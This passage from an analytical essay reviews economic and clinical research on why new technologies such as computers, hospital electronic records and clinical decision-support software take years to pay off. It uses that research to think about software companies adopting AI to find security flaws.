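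Owners were slow to do this partly because their old factories still made money. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share took roughly two more decades to reach half. A software company that starts using AI to find flaws has no building to replace, so it could well adjust faster. But David's history is an analogy, and showing that computers followed the same path requires data on firms.

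### Returns that grow over several years

*Computing Productivity* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2003) followed 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. It compared growth in each firm's computer use with growth in its output, first over one-year intervals and then over intervals of five to seven years. Over one year, computers contributed about as much to output as their cost would predict. Over the longer intervals, their contribution was up to five times as large.

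Brynjolfsson and Hitt's explanation is that computers need other investments that take years, such as new procedures and a different division of work. Measurement error is another possible explanation. If a firm's records of its computers contain errors, those errors make up most of a one-year change and pull the estimate towards zero, but they make up a smaller share of a seven-year change. The return would then have been high from the start rather than rising over time, though its unusual size would still need explaining. Firms that were growing for unrelated reasons may also have bought more computers, and a comparison of growth rates cannot fully rule that out.

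A more direct test is to measure the other investments. In *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002) tested whether computers, reorganized work and new products were complements, meaning that each raises the gain from the others. They found that firms with more of one also invested more in the others, and that the combination went with higher productivity. In a 1999 draft, Bresnahan and colleagues described the reorganization as broader jobs for ordinary workers, decisions made at lower levels and more self-managing teams.

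The main estimates came from a small sample of 250 firms, according to *Organizational Redesign Information Technologies and Workplace Productivity*, a later study of 6,542 workplaces. Firms may also adopt several new things together because their managers like new things. Showing that the combination causes the gain requires either a more detailed look at the work or a change that the firm did not choose.

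### What better machines did in valve factories

Bartel, Ichniowski and Shaw (2006), in *How Does Information Technology Affect Productivity?*, studied individual stages of production in factories that make valves, the metal devices that control flow through pipes. A worker sets up a computer-controlled cutting machine, the machine runs, and somebody inspects the valve. The researchers surveyed 212 American plants, about half of the country's valve plants with more than 20 employees, and asked how long each stage had taken for the plant's main product in 1997 and in 2002. Setup times roughly halved over the five years, and run and inspection times fell by about 30%.

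Newer cutting machines can do the work of several older ones, so Bartel and colleagues measured a plant's progress by how many fewer machines it needed to make the same valve. Plants that improved typically used about 1.7 fewer machines, which shortened setup time by around a third and run time by around a fifth. Plants that bought automatic inspection sensors cut their inspection time. Each technology sped up only the stages it was used in.

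This pattern is good evidence that the technology caused the gains. If the gains had come from good management at the plants that bought the equipment, every stage should have become shorter. The pattern is also the closest parallel in these studies to a software maker that adopts AI to find flaws. AI should shorten the search, but nothing in the valve data suggests that repair or testing would speed up as a result.

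The valve study only partly supports the idea that technology needs complementary change. Plants that introduced technical training cut their setup and run times further, but the machines saved no more time in those plants than in plants that did not introduce it. In an earlier draft of the study, *How Does Information Technology Really Affect Productivity?*, Bartel, Ichniowski and Shaw (2005) found that plants that bought new technology were also more likely to introduce training, teams or regular meetings with workers. This shows that managers thought these changes belonged together, which is weaker evidence than a finding that they work better together.

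Some of the benefit also appeared, less obviously, in what the plants made. Quicker setup makes small batches cheaper, so plants shifted towards custom valves. A quarter of them (25%) reported that a smaller share of orders came straight from the catalogue, while 13% reported a larger share. Cheap flaw-finding could similarly make it worthwhile to search code that nobody would have paid a person to read.

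Saving time increases output only if people use that time to produce more. In the 2005 draft, Bartel and colleagues calculate that better machines cut the time for a typical batch from 55 hours to 43, enough for 28% more batches a month, though the plant has to sell them. Research on AI coding tools has found a similar gap between code written and software released.

### What changed when American firms took over

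Bloom and colleagues used British census data on the IT equipment, other inputs, output and owners of more than 11,000 workplaces from 1995 to 2003. They concentrated on industries that use IT heavily, such as retail and wholesale. Comparing each workplace with itself over time, they found that 10% more IT was associated with about 0.5% more output per worker in workplaces owned by American multinationals, and about 0.1% more elsewhere. Workplaces owned by other foreign multinationals did no better than purely British ones. The difference was specific to IT, since American owners got no significantly larger return from buildings, materials or other machinery.

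American firms may have bought workplaces that already used computers well. To check, Bloom and colleagues looked only at workplaces that changed hands, before and after the sale. Each figure below is a sum of their estimates and gives the percentage rise in output per worker that goes with 1% more IT.

| New owner | Before takeover | First year after | Second and third years |
|---|---|---|---|
| American multinational | 0.026 | 0.048 | 0.095 |
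| Other foreign multinational | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| British firm | 0.094 | 0.029 | 0.029 |

Before the sale, the workplaces that Americans later bought got no more from their IT than the others did, and if anything they got less. The advantage appeared only in the second and third years after the sale, which fits the idea that the new owners needed time to reorganize.

The takeover results are the strongest evidence in the group that the gain comes from something about the owner and not the equipment, but they are weaker than they look in the table. The "before" column rests on 261 observations. The American advantage over other foreign owners in the second and third years is significant only at the 10% level, rather than the usual 5%, and so is the change in the American advantage from before to after. That change is measured against British buyers, and more than half of it comes from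 the unexplained drop in the British row. The larger sample of all workplaces, where the American advantage is significant at the 1% level, deserves more weight on whether the advantage exists, and the takeovers on whether it came with the workplace or with the owner.

Neither comparison shows what the owners did, so Bloom and colleagues studied 720 firms in seven European countries. Interviewers asked managers open questions about how they hired, promoted and rewarded people and dealt with poor performers, and scored the answers without telling the managers. American-owned firms scored higher. A firm whose score was one standard deviation above average got about twice as much from extra computers as a firm with an average score. Once the researchers allowed for this, American ownership no longer made a significant difference. Scores for other kinds of management, such as target-setting and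 monitoring, had no significant effect on the return to computers.

Bloom and colleagues estimate that the American advantage in using IT could account for about half the gap in productivity growth between the United States and Europe. Their study combines a dataset on takeovers, which has no management scores, with a separate dataset of management scores. Interviewers scored management only once, in 2006, so the study cannot show a firm improving its management and then getting more from its computers.

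*International Differences in the Adoption and Impact of New Information Technologies* (Bartel, Ichniowski and colleagues, 2009) seems to contradict this. It compared American and British valve plants and found that new technology had virtually the same effect on production efficiency in both. But it measured how fast plants worked, whereas Bloom and colleagues measured the value of everything a workplace produced, mostly in services. A cutting machine shortens a production run whoever owns the factory, while the value of a shop's stock-control system depends on what the staff do with its information. Similarly, AI can speed up the search for software flaws whoever uses it, but the value of the resulting list depends on what the staff do with it.

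### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson's *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) links the delay to the need for complementary change. Its central argument is about measurement. When a firm adopts a major new technology, it also invests in intangible capital, such as redesigned procedures and trained staff, and official statistics miss most of this investment.

A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who produce 100 units a year. For two years, ten of them stop producing and redesign the work around a new technology. Statisticians record 100 workers and 90 units a year, so productivity appears to fall by 10%. But if each year of redesign work is worth 10 units, the firm is still producing the equivalent of 100 units a year, and the statisticians have missed a tenth of its output.

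In the third year everyone returns to production and the firm makes 112 units. Measured productivity is now 12% above its starting point, which overstates the improvement because the firm is using an extra input, the new design, that the statisticians also don't count. If the design accounts for 4 of the 12 extra units, the firm has become only 8% more efficient. A graph of measured productivity dips and then rises well above its starting level, roughly in the shape of a J.

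Official statistics understate an economy's productivity while firms are rapidly building up intangible capital and overstate it once firms mainly use the capital they have already built. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level when intangible investment tied to computer hardware and software is included.

In this explanation the dip is largely an illusion, because the hypothetical firm was never worse off. A firm can also suffer a real dip, in which the new technology disrupts production and the firm gains nothing in return for the lost output. A manager looking at one year's accounts cannot easily tell the two apart.

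### Industrial AI and the profits of 2026

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* that manufacturing plants using AI had lower productivity and profits in the short run. These plants also shed workers, bought more industrial robots and accumulated more half-finished goods. The researchers collected their data with the US Census Bureau for 2017 and 2021, so the AI they studied predates today's language models.

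The inventory is the most useful detail for security. Half-finished goods pile up when one step in a factory gets ahead of the next, and confirmed flaws pile up in the same way when an organization finds them faster than it repairs them. In the December 2025 draft, McElheran and colleagues cite these changes as evidence that adjustment was costly and that the losses were not just measurement error.

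Early adopters that survived their initial losses later grew faster on average. If 100 plants adopt AI and 20 close, the growth of the other 80 overstates what the next adopter should expect.

More recent figures cover the newer kinds of AI, but they come from opinion surveys. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), eight in ten respondents reported that AI had improved their own productivity. According to ITPro's *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains* (2026), 37% thought it had contributed anything to their organization's operating profit, the same share as a year earlier. A summary of McKinsey's *The State of AI in 2025* (2025) gives 39% for the earlier year, but the difference hardly matters, since even a random sample of this size would be uncertain by about two percentage points either way.

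IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that the 2026 survey drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June. Respondents were estimating an effect that few companies calculate, and people tend to notice time saved in their own work more readily than changes in the company's accounts. The flat share is consistent with firms being in the dip of a J-curve, but it is equally consistent with many of them never coming out of it.

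McKinsey's *AI transformers versus tinkerers* reports that companies attributing at least 5% of their operating profit to AI are more than three and a half times as likely as others to expect AI to transform their business. Companies already making money from AI have good reason to expect more from it, so this is weak evidence that ambition leads to profit.

### Better firms, bad statistics or small effects

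The most obvious objection to these findings is selection, since well-run firms may both buy new technology and perform well. The valve and takeover studies do the most to address this. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that a plant's earlier productivity did not predict whether it used AI, but its size and structured management of production did. Because adopters were managed differently, it is hard to separate the effect of AI from the effect of management.

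Badly measured output could hide gains, especially in services, where better quality or more choice may never increase sales. Brynjolfsson and Hitt argue in *Beyond Computation* that the benefits of IT are disproportionately intangible. But poor measurement does not easily explain differences between firms in the same industry. Bloom and colleagues checked whether American owners had shifted profits to Britain on paper or charged higher prices, and neither explained their result.

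Slow adoption is a simpler explanation for disappointing national productivity figures. A technology that few firms use cannot raise them much, however well it works. Only 22.8% of American manufacturing plants used any AI in 2021. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 12% of respondents said their organizations were scaling up AI agents in IT, and 3% in manufacturing. Slow adoption can account for weak national figures without a J-curve, but it cannot explain why the same firm's returns grow over five to seven years.

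The effects may also be small for most firms. Bloom and colleagues report that IT capital per hour worked grew by about 22% a year in both the United States and Europe. At the returns most British workplaces got, that would add less than 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth in IT-heavy industries, compared with about 1.1 points at the returns American-owned workplaces got. An ordinary firm could therefore buy computers steadily for a decade, use them competently and raise its productivity by only about 3%.

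Anyone can defend a failed investment by saying that it is in the early part of a J-curve and the gains are still to come. This claim can be tested by checking whether the firm is changing its procedures and paying for training, and whether firms that started earlier are pulling ahead of those that started later. The claim does not hold for a firm that has bought an AI tool and changed nothing else.

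### When the output is an attack that did not happen

The valve study's method carries over to security almost unchanged. A software maker can record how long it takes to find, triage and repair comparable flaws and release the fixes, before and after it adopts AI, and see which steps became faster. The results from the valve plants suggest that only the step that got the new tool will speed up. If so, the company will need to complement the AI with more capacity to repair flaws.

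Prevented attacks are much harder to count than valves. If 4% of companies suffered a serious breach in a year and AI tools cut this to 2%, we would expect two breaches among 100 companies with the tools and four among 100 without, a difference that could easily arise by chance. A researcher would need about 1,140 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. Bartel and colleagues got clear results from 212 plants because every plant has a setup time, whereas most companies have no serious breach in a given year, with or without AI.

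Better detection can also make a safer company look worse in the records. But if companies with strong security teams adopt the tools first, the tools can look more effective than they are.

A prevented attack does not appear in company accounts. The invented firm in the J-curve example eventually sells 112 units, and its accounts show the gain even if they misstate its cause. By contrast, a firm that spends ten people's time on closing flaws records the cost every year, but the benefit is visible only as a loss that its competitors suffer and it does not. Managers who judge the spending by results may therefore cut it before the complementary changes are in place.

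Delay is also more dangerous in security than in manufacturing, because a valve maker can make up output lost during the transition, but a software maker cannot undo a breach. Software makers have had AI that finds many serious flaws only since 2026. If the lag resembles the one after American takeovers, even companies that adapt well may not see much benefit until 2028.

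## What happened when hospitals installed electronic records

Hospitals are a closer comparison for security than valve factories, because much of their work is preventing harm and they record every death. American hospitals replaced paper charts with electronic records at different times over about two decades, so researchers can compare hospitals that had switched with those that had not.

### What changes on the ward

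In a hospital that uses paper records, a doctor writes a drug order in the patient's chart. A nurse or clerk passes it to the pharmacy, a pharmacist reads the handwriting and sends the drug, and a nurse gives it to the patient and notes the time. Test results and earlier notes may be in other departments. An electronic health record puts all of this in one file that staff can open from any computer.

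Computerized ordering, which most hospitals added later, requires doctors to enter their orders on a screen. The orders go straight to the pharmacy, laboratory or radiology department in a standard form, and the software can warn about a dose or an allergy. Computerized ordering disrupts the ward more than the electronic record does, because it changes how doctors start a treatment.

*The Trillion Dollar Conundrum* (Dranove, Forman and colleagues, 2012) quotes an official estimate that a typical urban hospital would pay $3 million to $9 million for electronic records and about $1 million a year to maintain them. By 2009, at least 70% of the hospitals in the study had each of the basic parts, such as a shared database of patient information, but fewer than a quarter had doctors entering orders electronically.

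To speed up adoption, Congress passed the HITECH Act in 2009, which paid hospitals and doctors to adopt electronic records and use them in approved ways. AONL (2017), an association of nurse leaders, puts the programme's cost at $27 billion, though other published totals range from $19 billion to $34 billion. The share of eligible hospitals with electronic records grew by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments and by 14.2 points a year afterwards. Among hospitals that the programme excluded, growth rose from 0.1 points a year to 3.3, so the subsidy probably added about eight points a year. This is good evidence that the payments increased adoption, but it doesn't show whether patients did any better.

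### Three children's hospitals

The Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh switched to computerized ordering within six days. In *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation*, Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005) studied 1,942 children transferred there from other hospitals before or after the switch. The death rate rose from 2.8% (39 of 1,394) to 6.6% (36 of 548). When the researchers adjusted for other factors linked to death, the odds of dying were 3.28 times as high after the switch as before it (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55).

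In a 2006 interview, *Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality*, Joseph Carcillo, one of the researchers, explained what he thought had gone wrong. Writing an order by hand took seconds, but ordering for a child in intensive care could take 10 to 20 clicks. While a pharmacist was working on an order, the doctor could not add another. Nurses used to make up urgent drugs from a machine near the bed, but now had to wait for the order to go through the computer. *Computerized order system linked with increased pediatric mortality* (Carr and First, 2014) adds that the hospital had moved drugs from the bedside to its pharmacy.

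Seattle Children's Hospital installed the same system in 2003, after its leaders had worked with Pittsburgh's to identify the problems. According to a US government summary of the study by Del Beccaro, Jeffries and Eisenberg (2006), the Seattle hospital prepared standard sets of orders to save doctors time, kept a way to get emergency drugs without the computer, and stressed that doctors and nurses still had to talk face to face. Deaths in intensive care fell slightly, but the drop could easily be due to chance.

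Lucile Packard Children's Hospital at Stanford spent 18 months planning before it switched to computerized ordering in November 2007. Christopher Longhurst, who led the hospital's study, described the preparation in *Finally, some good news about CPOE* (Today's Hospitalist, 2010). Staff redesigned their work around the system and ran it alongside the paper process before relying on it. They turned on few warnings, because doctors who see too many stop paying attention. For six months they kept orders for critically ill premature babies on paper, because they could not register those babies on the computer fast enough.

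| Hospital | Patients counted | Months before and after | Death rate before | Death rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | Children transferred from other hospitals | 13 and 5 | 2.80% | 6.57% |
| Seattle | Children in intensive care | 13 and 13 | 4.22% | 3.46% |
| Stanford | All inpatients except obstetric ones | 82 and 18 | 1.01% | 0.72% |

It may well be true that careful rollouts save lives and hasty ones increase deaths, but each study compares a hospital with its own past, so anything else that changed at the same time could explain the result. In Lucile Packard Children's Hospital Stanford's *Stanford/Packard Study Shows For First Time Decrease In Mortality* (2010), Longhurst listed new intensive-care staffing, rapid response teams and a training programme for nurses among the changes of those years, and called the result a correlation. Even after adjustment for how many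 deaths similar hospitals would expect, the estimated 20% fall in mortality had a confidence interval of 0.8% to 40%.

Critics made the same point about Pittsburgh. Schneider, Spooner and colleagues (2006) titled their letter *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes*, blaming procedures that the hospital changed along with the software. The season could also explain the increase. MDedge, a medical news site, dates the switch to October 2002, so the five months afterwards were mostly winter, when children catch more serious infections, while the 13 months before covered every season. But Seattle's first five months were also mostly winter, and deaths there did not rise.

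Seattle's result is not conclusive either. The children most like Pittsburgh's were the 284 whom other hospitals had transferred to Seattle's intensive care unit. Their death rate fell from 9.6% to 6.29%, according to Del Beccaro and colleagues, which works out at 12 deaths before the switch and 10 after. With so few deaths, the odds of dying after the switch could be anywhere from a quarter to one and a half times the odds before, by a rough calculation. A rise in deaths as large as Pittsburgh's is therefore unlikely, but the result does not show that the system was harmless.

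A study summarized by NEJM Journal Watch removes some of these doubts by using a comparison group. It compared Medicare patients, who are mostly over 65, at 17 hospitals that moved to a new electronic record in a single day with those at 399 other hospitals in the same regions. Deaths, readmissions and adverse events did not change in the 90 days after the move. A sudden switch is evidently not dangerous in itself, although these moves took place in 2010 to 2012, when hospitals and software makers had far more experience than in 2002.

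Preventing errors also did not always prevent harm. MDedge notes that an earlier study at Pittsburgh had found fewer adverse drug events (injuries from medicines) after the same installation that Han and colleagues linked to extra deaths. PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, describes a study of other hospitalized children in which computerized ordering reduced the serious medication errors that reached patients but not the injuries. A hospital that counted only errors would have reported a success, much like a software company that counts only the flaws it has found.

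### Costs fell where skilled workers were nearby

Difference-in-differences studies of thousands of hospitals are less affected by other changes at any one hospital. *The effects of health information technology on the costs and quality* (Agha 2014) analysed 2.5 million Medicare admissions at 3,900 hospitals between 1998 and 2005. Hospitals that adopted the technology billed 1.3% more, though this result fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and there were no savings even after five years. The technology had little effect on deaths, adverse drug events or readmissions.

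Dranove and colleagues found a similar average for 1996 to 2009, with operating costs per admission rising by 1% or 2% after adoption. They suspected that the effect varied widely between hospitals, because each has to adapt the software to its own work and needs skilled people to do so. They therefore classed counties as IT-intensive if they were in the top quarter for the share of firms that made or relied heavily on information technology. The table gives the change in costs per admission from three years after adoption, where "advanced" means doctors entering their own orders or notes.

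| Location | Basic records | Advanced systems |
|---|---|---|
| IT-intensive counties | −3.4% | −2.2% |
| Other counties | +1.3% | +3.8% |

The 1.3% rise could be due to chance, and the 2.2% fall is only marginally significant. Even so, for an average hospital with annual costs of $61 million, the gap between the two kinds of county with advanced systems comes to about $3.7 million a year. The Health Care Blog (2012) illustrates the explanation with hospitals in Milwaukee, which did well with software from Epic, a company also based in Wisconsin.

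IT-intensive counties also tend to be richer and more urban, and those differences, rather than IT, might have held hospital costs down. Dranove and colleagues allowed for income, education and population, and for different cost trends in the two kinds of county. The result also held when they predicted each hospital's adoption from its distance to software makers, which should have little to do with how well it controls its costs.

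Experience inside the hospital mattered less than location. Hospitals that already employed more programmers and used more software had a smaller initial rise in costs with advanced systems, but the others soon caught up, perhaps by hiring. A hospital cannot move to a place with more skilled workers, and the disadvantage of being in a place with fewer lasted at least six years.

### Which patients gained

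Agha's result for deaths is also an average. Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Can Health Care Information Technology Save Babies?*, studied newborns, whose doctors may need the mother's records quickly. They linked birth and death certificates from 2,525 American counties for 1995 to 2006 to the share of births in hospitals with electronic records. When that share rose by ten percentage points, about 16 fewer babies per 100,000 died in their first 28 days, compared with an average of 521 deaths per 100,000.

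Deaths linked to premature birth and complications of pregnancy fell, but deaths from accidents, sudden infant death syndrome and birth defects, which better records should not affect, did not. Miller and Tucker also estimated the benefit using differences in state privacy laws, which make electronic records less attractive to hospitals but have no obvious connection with how healthy local babies are. This estimate was, if anything, larger.

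The estimate implies that moving every hospital in a county from paper to electronic records would prevent 160 newborn deaths per 100,000 births, or nearly a third of all newborn deaths. That is a lot to expect from better access to information, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

*Health Information Technology and Patient Outcomes* (McCullough, Parente and Town, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) examines which older patients benefit from electronic records. It covers more than 6.6 million Medicare admissions from 2002 to 2007 for pneumonia, heart failure, narrowed heart arteries and heart attack. Heart attack served as a control because staff treat it by a well-known protocol and have little time to consult a computer. If deaths from heart attack had fallen too, the cause would probably have been general improvement at the hospital.

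Electronic records made no difference to the typical patient with any of the four conditions. Among the sickest patients, deaths fell for the three conditions other than heart attack. The gains were clearest for pneumonia patients who needed several kinds of specialist or had a lot of clinical information to track. Across all patients with those three conditions, hospitals that adopted both electronic records and computerized ordering had about 200 fewer deaths per 100,000 admissions. Automated treatment guidelines, which the subsidy programme encouraged, had no measurable effect on the average patient. A benefit confined to a small group of patients is easy to miss in an average, which helps to reconcile Agha's result with the more hopeful ones.

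### Whether hospitals improve with practice

*Electronic Health Records Associated With Lower Hospital Mortality* (Lin, Jha and Adler-Milstein, 2018) is the usual source for the claim that the benefits of electronic records take time. The researchers counted the functions in each hospital's system, such as viewing test results, and tracked deaths within 30 days of admission among older patients with any of 15 common conditions. The sample was 3,249 hospitals between 2008 and 2013, according to UCSF's *Hospital Quality Improves Over Time with EHRs, Study Finds* (2018).

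At the start, mortality was 0.11 percentage points higher for each function a hospital had. Each of those functions was then associated with a fall of 0.09 points a year as it matured, and each newly added function with a fall of 0.21 points a year. At these rates, the falls associated with an original function would have offset its higher starting mortality in about 15 months.

That resembles the J-curve in the productivity studies, but the researchers did not observe deaths rising after an installation. The higher initial death rate comes from comparing different hospitals in 2008, and those with more functions may have had sicker patients than the adjustment captured. Hospitals with unusually high death rates also tend to move back towards the average whatever they do, which would look like an effect of the software maturing.

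The implied gains are also very large. MDLinx's *Despite initial challenges, EHRs are being associated with reduced hospital mortality rates* reports that the average hospital had 5.7 functions at the start and a death rate of 13.46 per 100 admissions. As those functions matured, that alone would cut the rate by about half a death per 100 admissions each year. In less than five months, the reduction would match the benefit that McCullough and colleagues attribute to electronic records and ordering together.

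The two teams disagree on other points. McCullough and colleagues found no sign that hospitals got better with practice, and they found gains mainly in large hospitals with very sick patients. Lin and colleagues found the biggest gains in small and non-teaching hospitals. Timing may explain some of the disagreement, since the first study ended before the subsidies and the second covers the years in which they took effect. Lin and colleagues suggested that large hospitals already had programmes to improve care, while installing the system may have prompted small hospitals to start a wider effort to do so. If so, part of the fall in deaths came from that effort.

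The evidence for a delay is stronger for costs than for deaths. Dranove and colleagues followed the same hospitals year by year around the date of adoption. Costs rose by 1.9% just after hospitals installed advanced systems, then gradually returned to their old level. Costs fell back faster with basic systems. In less favourable places, though, costs were still well above their old level years later.

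### When nearly every hospital has a system

By 2024 almost all American general hospitals had electronic records, according to *Non-Federal Acute Care Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption, 2008–2024*, published by ONC, the US government's health technology office. Researchers now have few hospitals without electronic records to compare against, so recent studies compare one records system with another.

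Lin and Olson (2025), in *Reassessing the impact of health IT*, found that the effects depend heavily on the software maker. Hospitals that bought from certain makers cut costs by 3.1–4.7%, or reduced the rate of adverse drug events by 0.38–1.68 percentage points. With other makers' systems, costs rose, care got worse or nothing changed. Lin and Olson describe this as a hidden cost of the subsidy programme, which paid for adoption and let hospitals choose the system.

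Longhurst had argued the opposite in 2010, that the choice of software mattered less than how a hospital set it up. He cited tests at 62 hospitals, in which researchers entered dangerous orders to see whether the system would catch them. The six best hospitals used six different makers, and some makers had customers among both the best and the worst. Pittsburgh and Seattle also support him, since they installed the same product and had different outcomes. Both findings can be true, because a system can be better on average and still do badly in a hospital that sets it up poorly. Well-run hospitals may also have favoured certain makers, which would make those makers' software look better than it is.

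The benefit can also depend on which system neighbouring hospitals bought. Dix, Moran and Nguyen (2024), in *Costs of Technological Frictions*, studied pairs of American hospitals that began using systems from the same maker, which makes it easier to exchange records. Charges for patients transferred between the two hospitals fell by 3.7%, and hospital admissions within 60 days of a referral fell by 11%. The effects were largest for high-risk patients, which fits McCullough and colleagues' finding that the gains come from coordinating complicated care.

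### An opponent who adapts

Security teams face some of the same difficulties when they adopt AI tools. Pittsburgh's doctors lost their quick route to emergency drugs, and a software company could make a similar mistake by requiring a new AI review for every repair, even when criminals are already exploiting the flaw. Dranove and colleagues' results are a warning for organizations like the hospital in the payroll example, which would have to adapt a security tool to its own systems in a place where skilled people may be scarce.

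But a hospital that is slow to learn its new records system still faces much the same illnesses afterward, because diseases do not adapt to what it buys. Attackers do adapt, so a company that is slow to learn a new security tool may find that the attacks have changed in the meantime.

Adaptation by attackers also undermines the methods that make the hospital studies convincing. Just as McCullough and colleagues used heart attacks as a control, a security researcher could compare break-ins through software flaws, which AI flaw-finding should reduce, with break-ins through stolen passwords, which it should not. But if attackers who can no longer find flaws steal passwords instead, the drop in flaw break-ins causes a rise in password break-ins, which are then no longer a fair control.

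Comparing organizations that have the tools with those that don't has a similar problem. Suppose each group suffers ten successful attacks a year. The first group buys AI tools and stops four, and the attackers go after the second group instead, which now suffers 14. The total is still 20, but the difference-in-differences estimate is that the tools prevented eight attacks, because the first group's count fell by four while the second group's rose by four.

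## Trials of clinical decision support

The warnings in computerized ordering systems are one form of decision support, software that advises staff about individual patients at the point of care. Decision support is the closest medical parallel to AI that finds flaws in code, because in both, a machine points out a problem and a busy person has to act on it.

Researchers have run well over a hundred controlled trials of clinical decision support. The trials can measure whether the advice was correct, whether clinicians changed what they did, and whether patients ended up healthier. Systems that do well on one of these measures often do poorly on the next.

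### Better care for six patients in a hundred

*Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) combined 122 controlled trials, most of them randomized, with 1.2 million patients and 10,790 clinicians. Decision support raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6). In the typical comparison group, 39.4% of patients received that care, so the software brought the share to about 45%, still less than half.

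Gains varied widely around the average. In the most successful quarter of trials, they ranged from 10 to 62 points. Chance explains only about a quarter of the variation between trials, so some systems did work much better than others. Kwan and colleagues found larger gains in children's care and where clinicians had seldom followed the recommendation before. But accounting for both factors left the variation almost unchanged, and they concluded that achieving a worthwhile improvement is still largely trial and error.

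Patients' health improved much less. Thirty of the trials reported clinical results, such as whether patients reached a target blood pressure or avoided bleeding, and the median improvement was 0.3 percentage points. In a quarter of these results, patients with decision support did worse by at least 0.7 points. *Computerized clinical decision support systems for chronic disease management*, an earlier review of 55 trials, reports a similar difference. Of the 48 trials that measured what clinicians did, 25 found an improvement, compared with 11 of the 36 that measured patients' health.

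Arithmetic explains part of the drop. Suppose a system covers 1,000 patients and gets the recommended drug to 58 more of them, and the drug prevents a stroke in one patient out of 50 during the trial. The system would prevent about one stroke, too few to distinguish from chance in a trial of that size. The drop could also occur because some recommendations do patients little good. Kwan and colleagues advise hospitals to check how strongly a recommended step affects health before adding another warning to the screen.

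### Advice that clinicians follow

In *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems*, Kawamoto, Houlihan and colleagues (2005) reviewed 70 trials to identify the design features that successful systems shared. The systems significantly improved clinical practice in 68% of the trials. Success was more likely if the system gave its advice automatically during clinicians' normal work, recommended an action instead of only assessing the patient, gave the advice when and where the clinician was deciding, and used a computer to generate it. Of the 32 systems with all four features, 30 significantly improved clinical practice.

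In *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems*, Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues (2013) repeated the analysis with 162 randomized trials and found that automatic advice no longer predicted success. Systems that put their advice inside the electronic chart or the ordering screen did worse. The researchers estimated that a system with a 50% chance of success without this feature would have about a 27% chance with it.

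Roshanov and colleagues suspect alert fatigue, the loss of attention that Stanford's children's hospital tried to prevent by turning on few warnings. This could also explain why their results conflict with those of Kawamoto and colleagues, whose search for trials ended in 2003, before most doctors worked on screens full of competing warnings. The value of automatic advice is still an open question. *A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions* (Van de Velde and colleagues, 2018) lists two earlier analyses that support it and two that do not.

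Reviewers agree more about requiring clinicians to give a reason when they reject advice. In Roshanov and colleagues' analysis, this feature would raise a 50% chance of success to 92% (confidence interval 66% to 98%). Kwan and colleagues found a smaller benefit of 4.8 extra percentage points of recommended care, with a confidence interval starting at 0.1. The estimates differ partly because Roshanov and colleagues counted each trial as a success or a failure, so a small improvement that moves many trials from failure to success looks large.

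Both teams compared different trials with each other, so the feature may not have caused all of the improvement. For example, designers may demand a reason only for their most important warnings, which clinicians would heed more often anyway.

Kwan and colleagues found a similar benefit, 4.4 points, when the clinician could carry out the recommended action from within the warning. The equivalent in software is a report that comes with a fix ready to test.

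### Why doctors dismiss most warnings

An override occurs when a user dismisses an automated warning and carries on. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that doctors at two Saudi hospitals prescribed 5.1 million medications, received 4.4 million software alerts, and overrode 95% of the alerts. Alerts were most frequent in inpatient prescribing, at 323 for every 100 medications. Published override rates for drug-interaction warnings elsewhere range from 55% to 98%.

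A high override rate can be reasonable when most alerts are irrelevant. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, reviewers compared 382 medication alerts with the patients' records and judged only 28 of them, or 7.3%, clinically relevant. They had chosen drugs because doctors often overrode their alerts, so the share among all alerts is probably higher.

That doctor would also have missed all 28 alerts that mattered. At the Saudi hospitals, reviewers most often judged an override to be a mistake when it involved a drug allergy, which can kill. Alert fatigue is dangerous because doctors who learn to click past hundreds of useless warnings also click past the rare important one. Security teams face the same problem with alerts from their monitoring software.

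Clinicians also often don't use the software. *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?* (Kouri, Yamada and colleagues, 2022) estimated average uptake at about 34%. Kwan and colleagues found that alert fatigue had been considered when designing or introducing the system in only 17 of their 122 trials.

### A warning that worked too well

One remedy is to make an important warning hard to dismiss. Brian Strom and his colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested this with a warning about prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Strom called this "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter".

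The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to two groups. In the control group, a pharmacist called the prescriber, as usual, and recommended stopping the combination. In the other group, the computer blocked the order unless the clinician certified that the patient had a particular kind of pneumonia or contacted the pharmacist. According to Penn Medicine, clinicians dropped the drug after 57.2% of alerts in the blocked group and 13.5% in the control group.

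The university's ethics board ended the trial after six months because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it. Two were waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, but none came to harm. The same board had at first refused to approve the trial because it thought the block would so obviously work that denying it to the control group was unethical.

The trial counted it as a success whenever a clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, whether the order was dangerous or necessary. The 57.2% therefore shows that the block changed behaviour, but not whether patients were safer. About 300 patients a year at Penn's hospitals receive both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. Roshanov and colleagues add that even requiring an explanation becomes dangerous if clinicians accept bad advice to avoid typing one.

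### Two sepsis alarms

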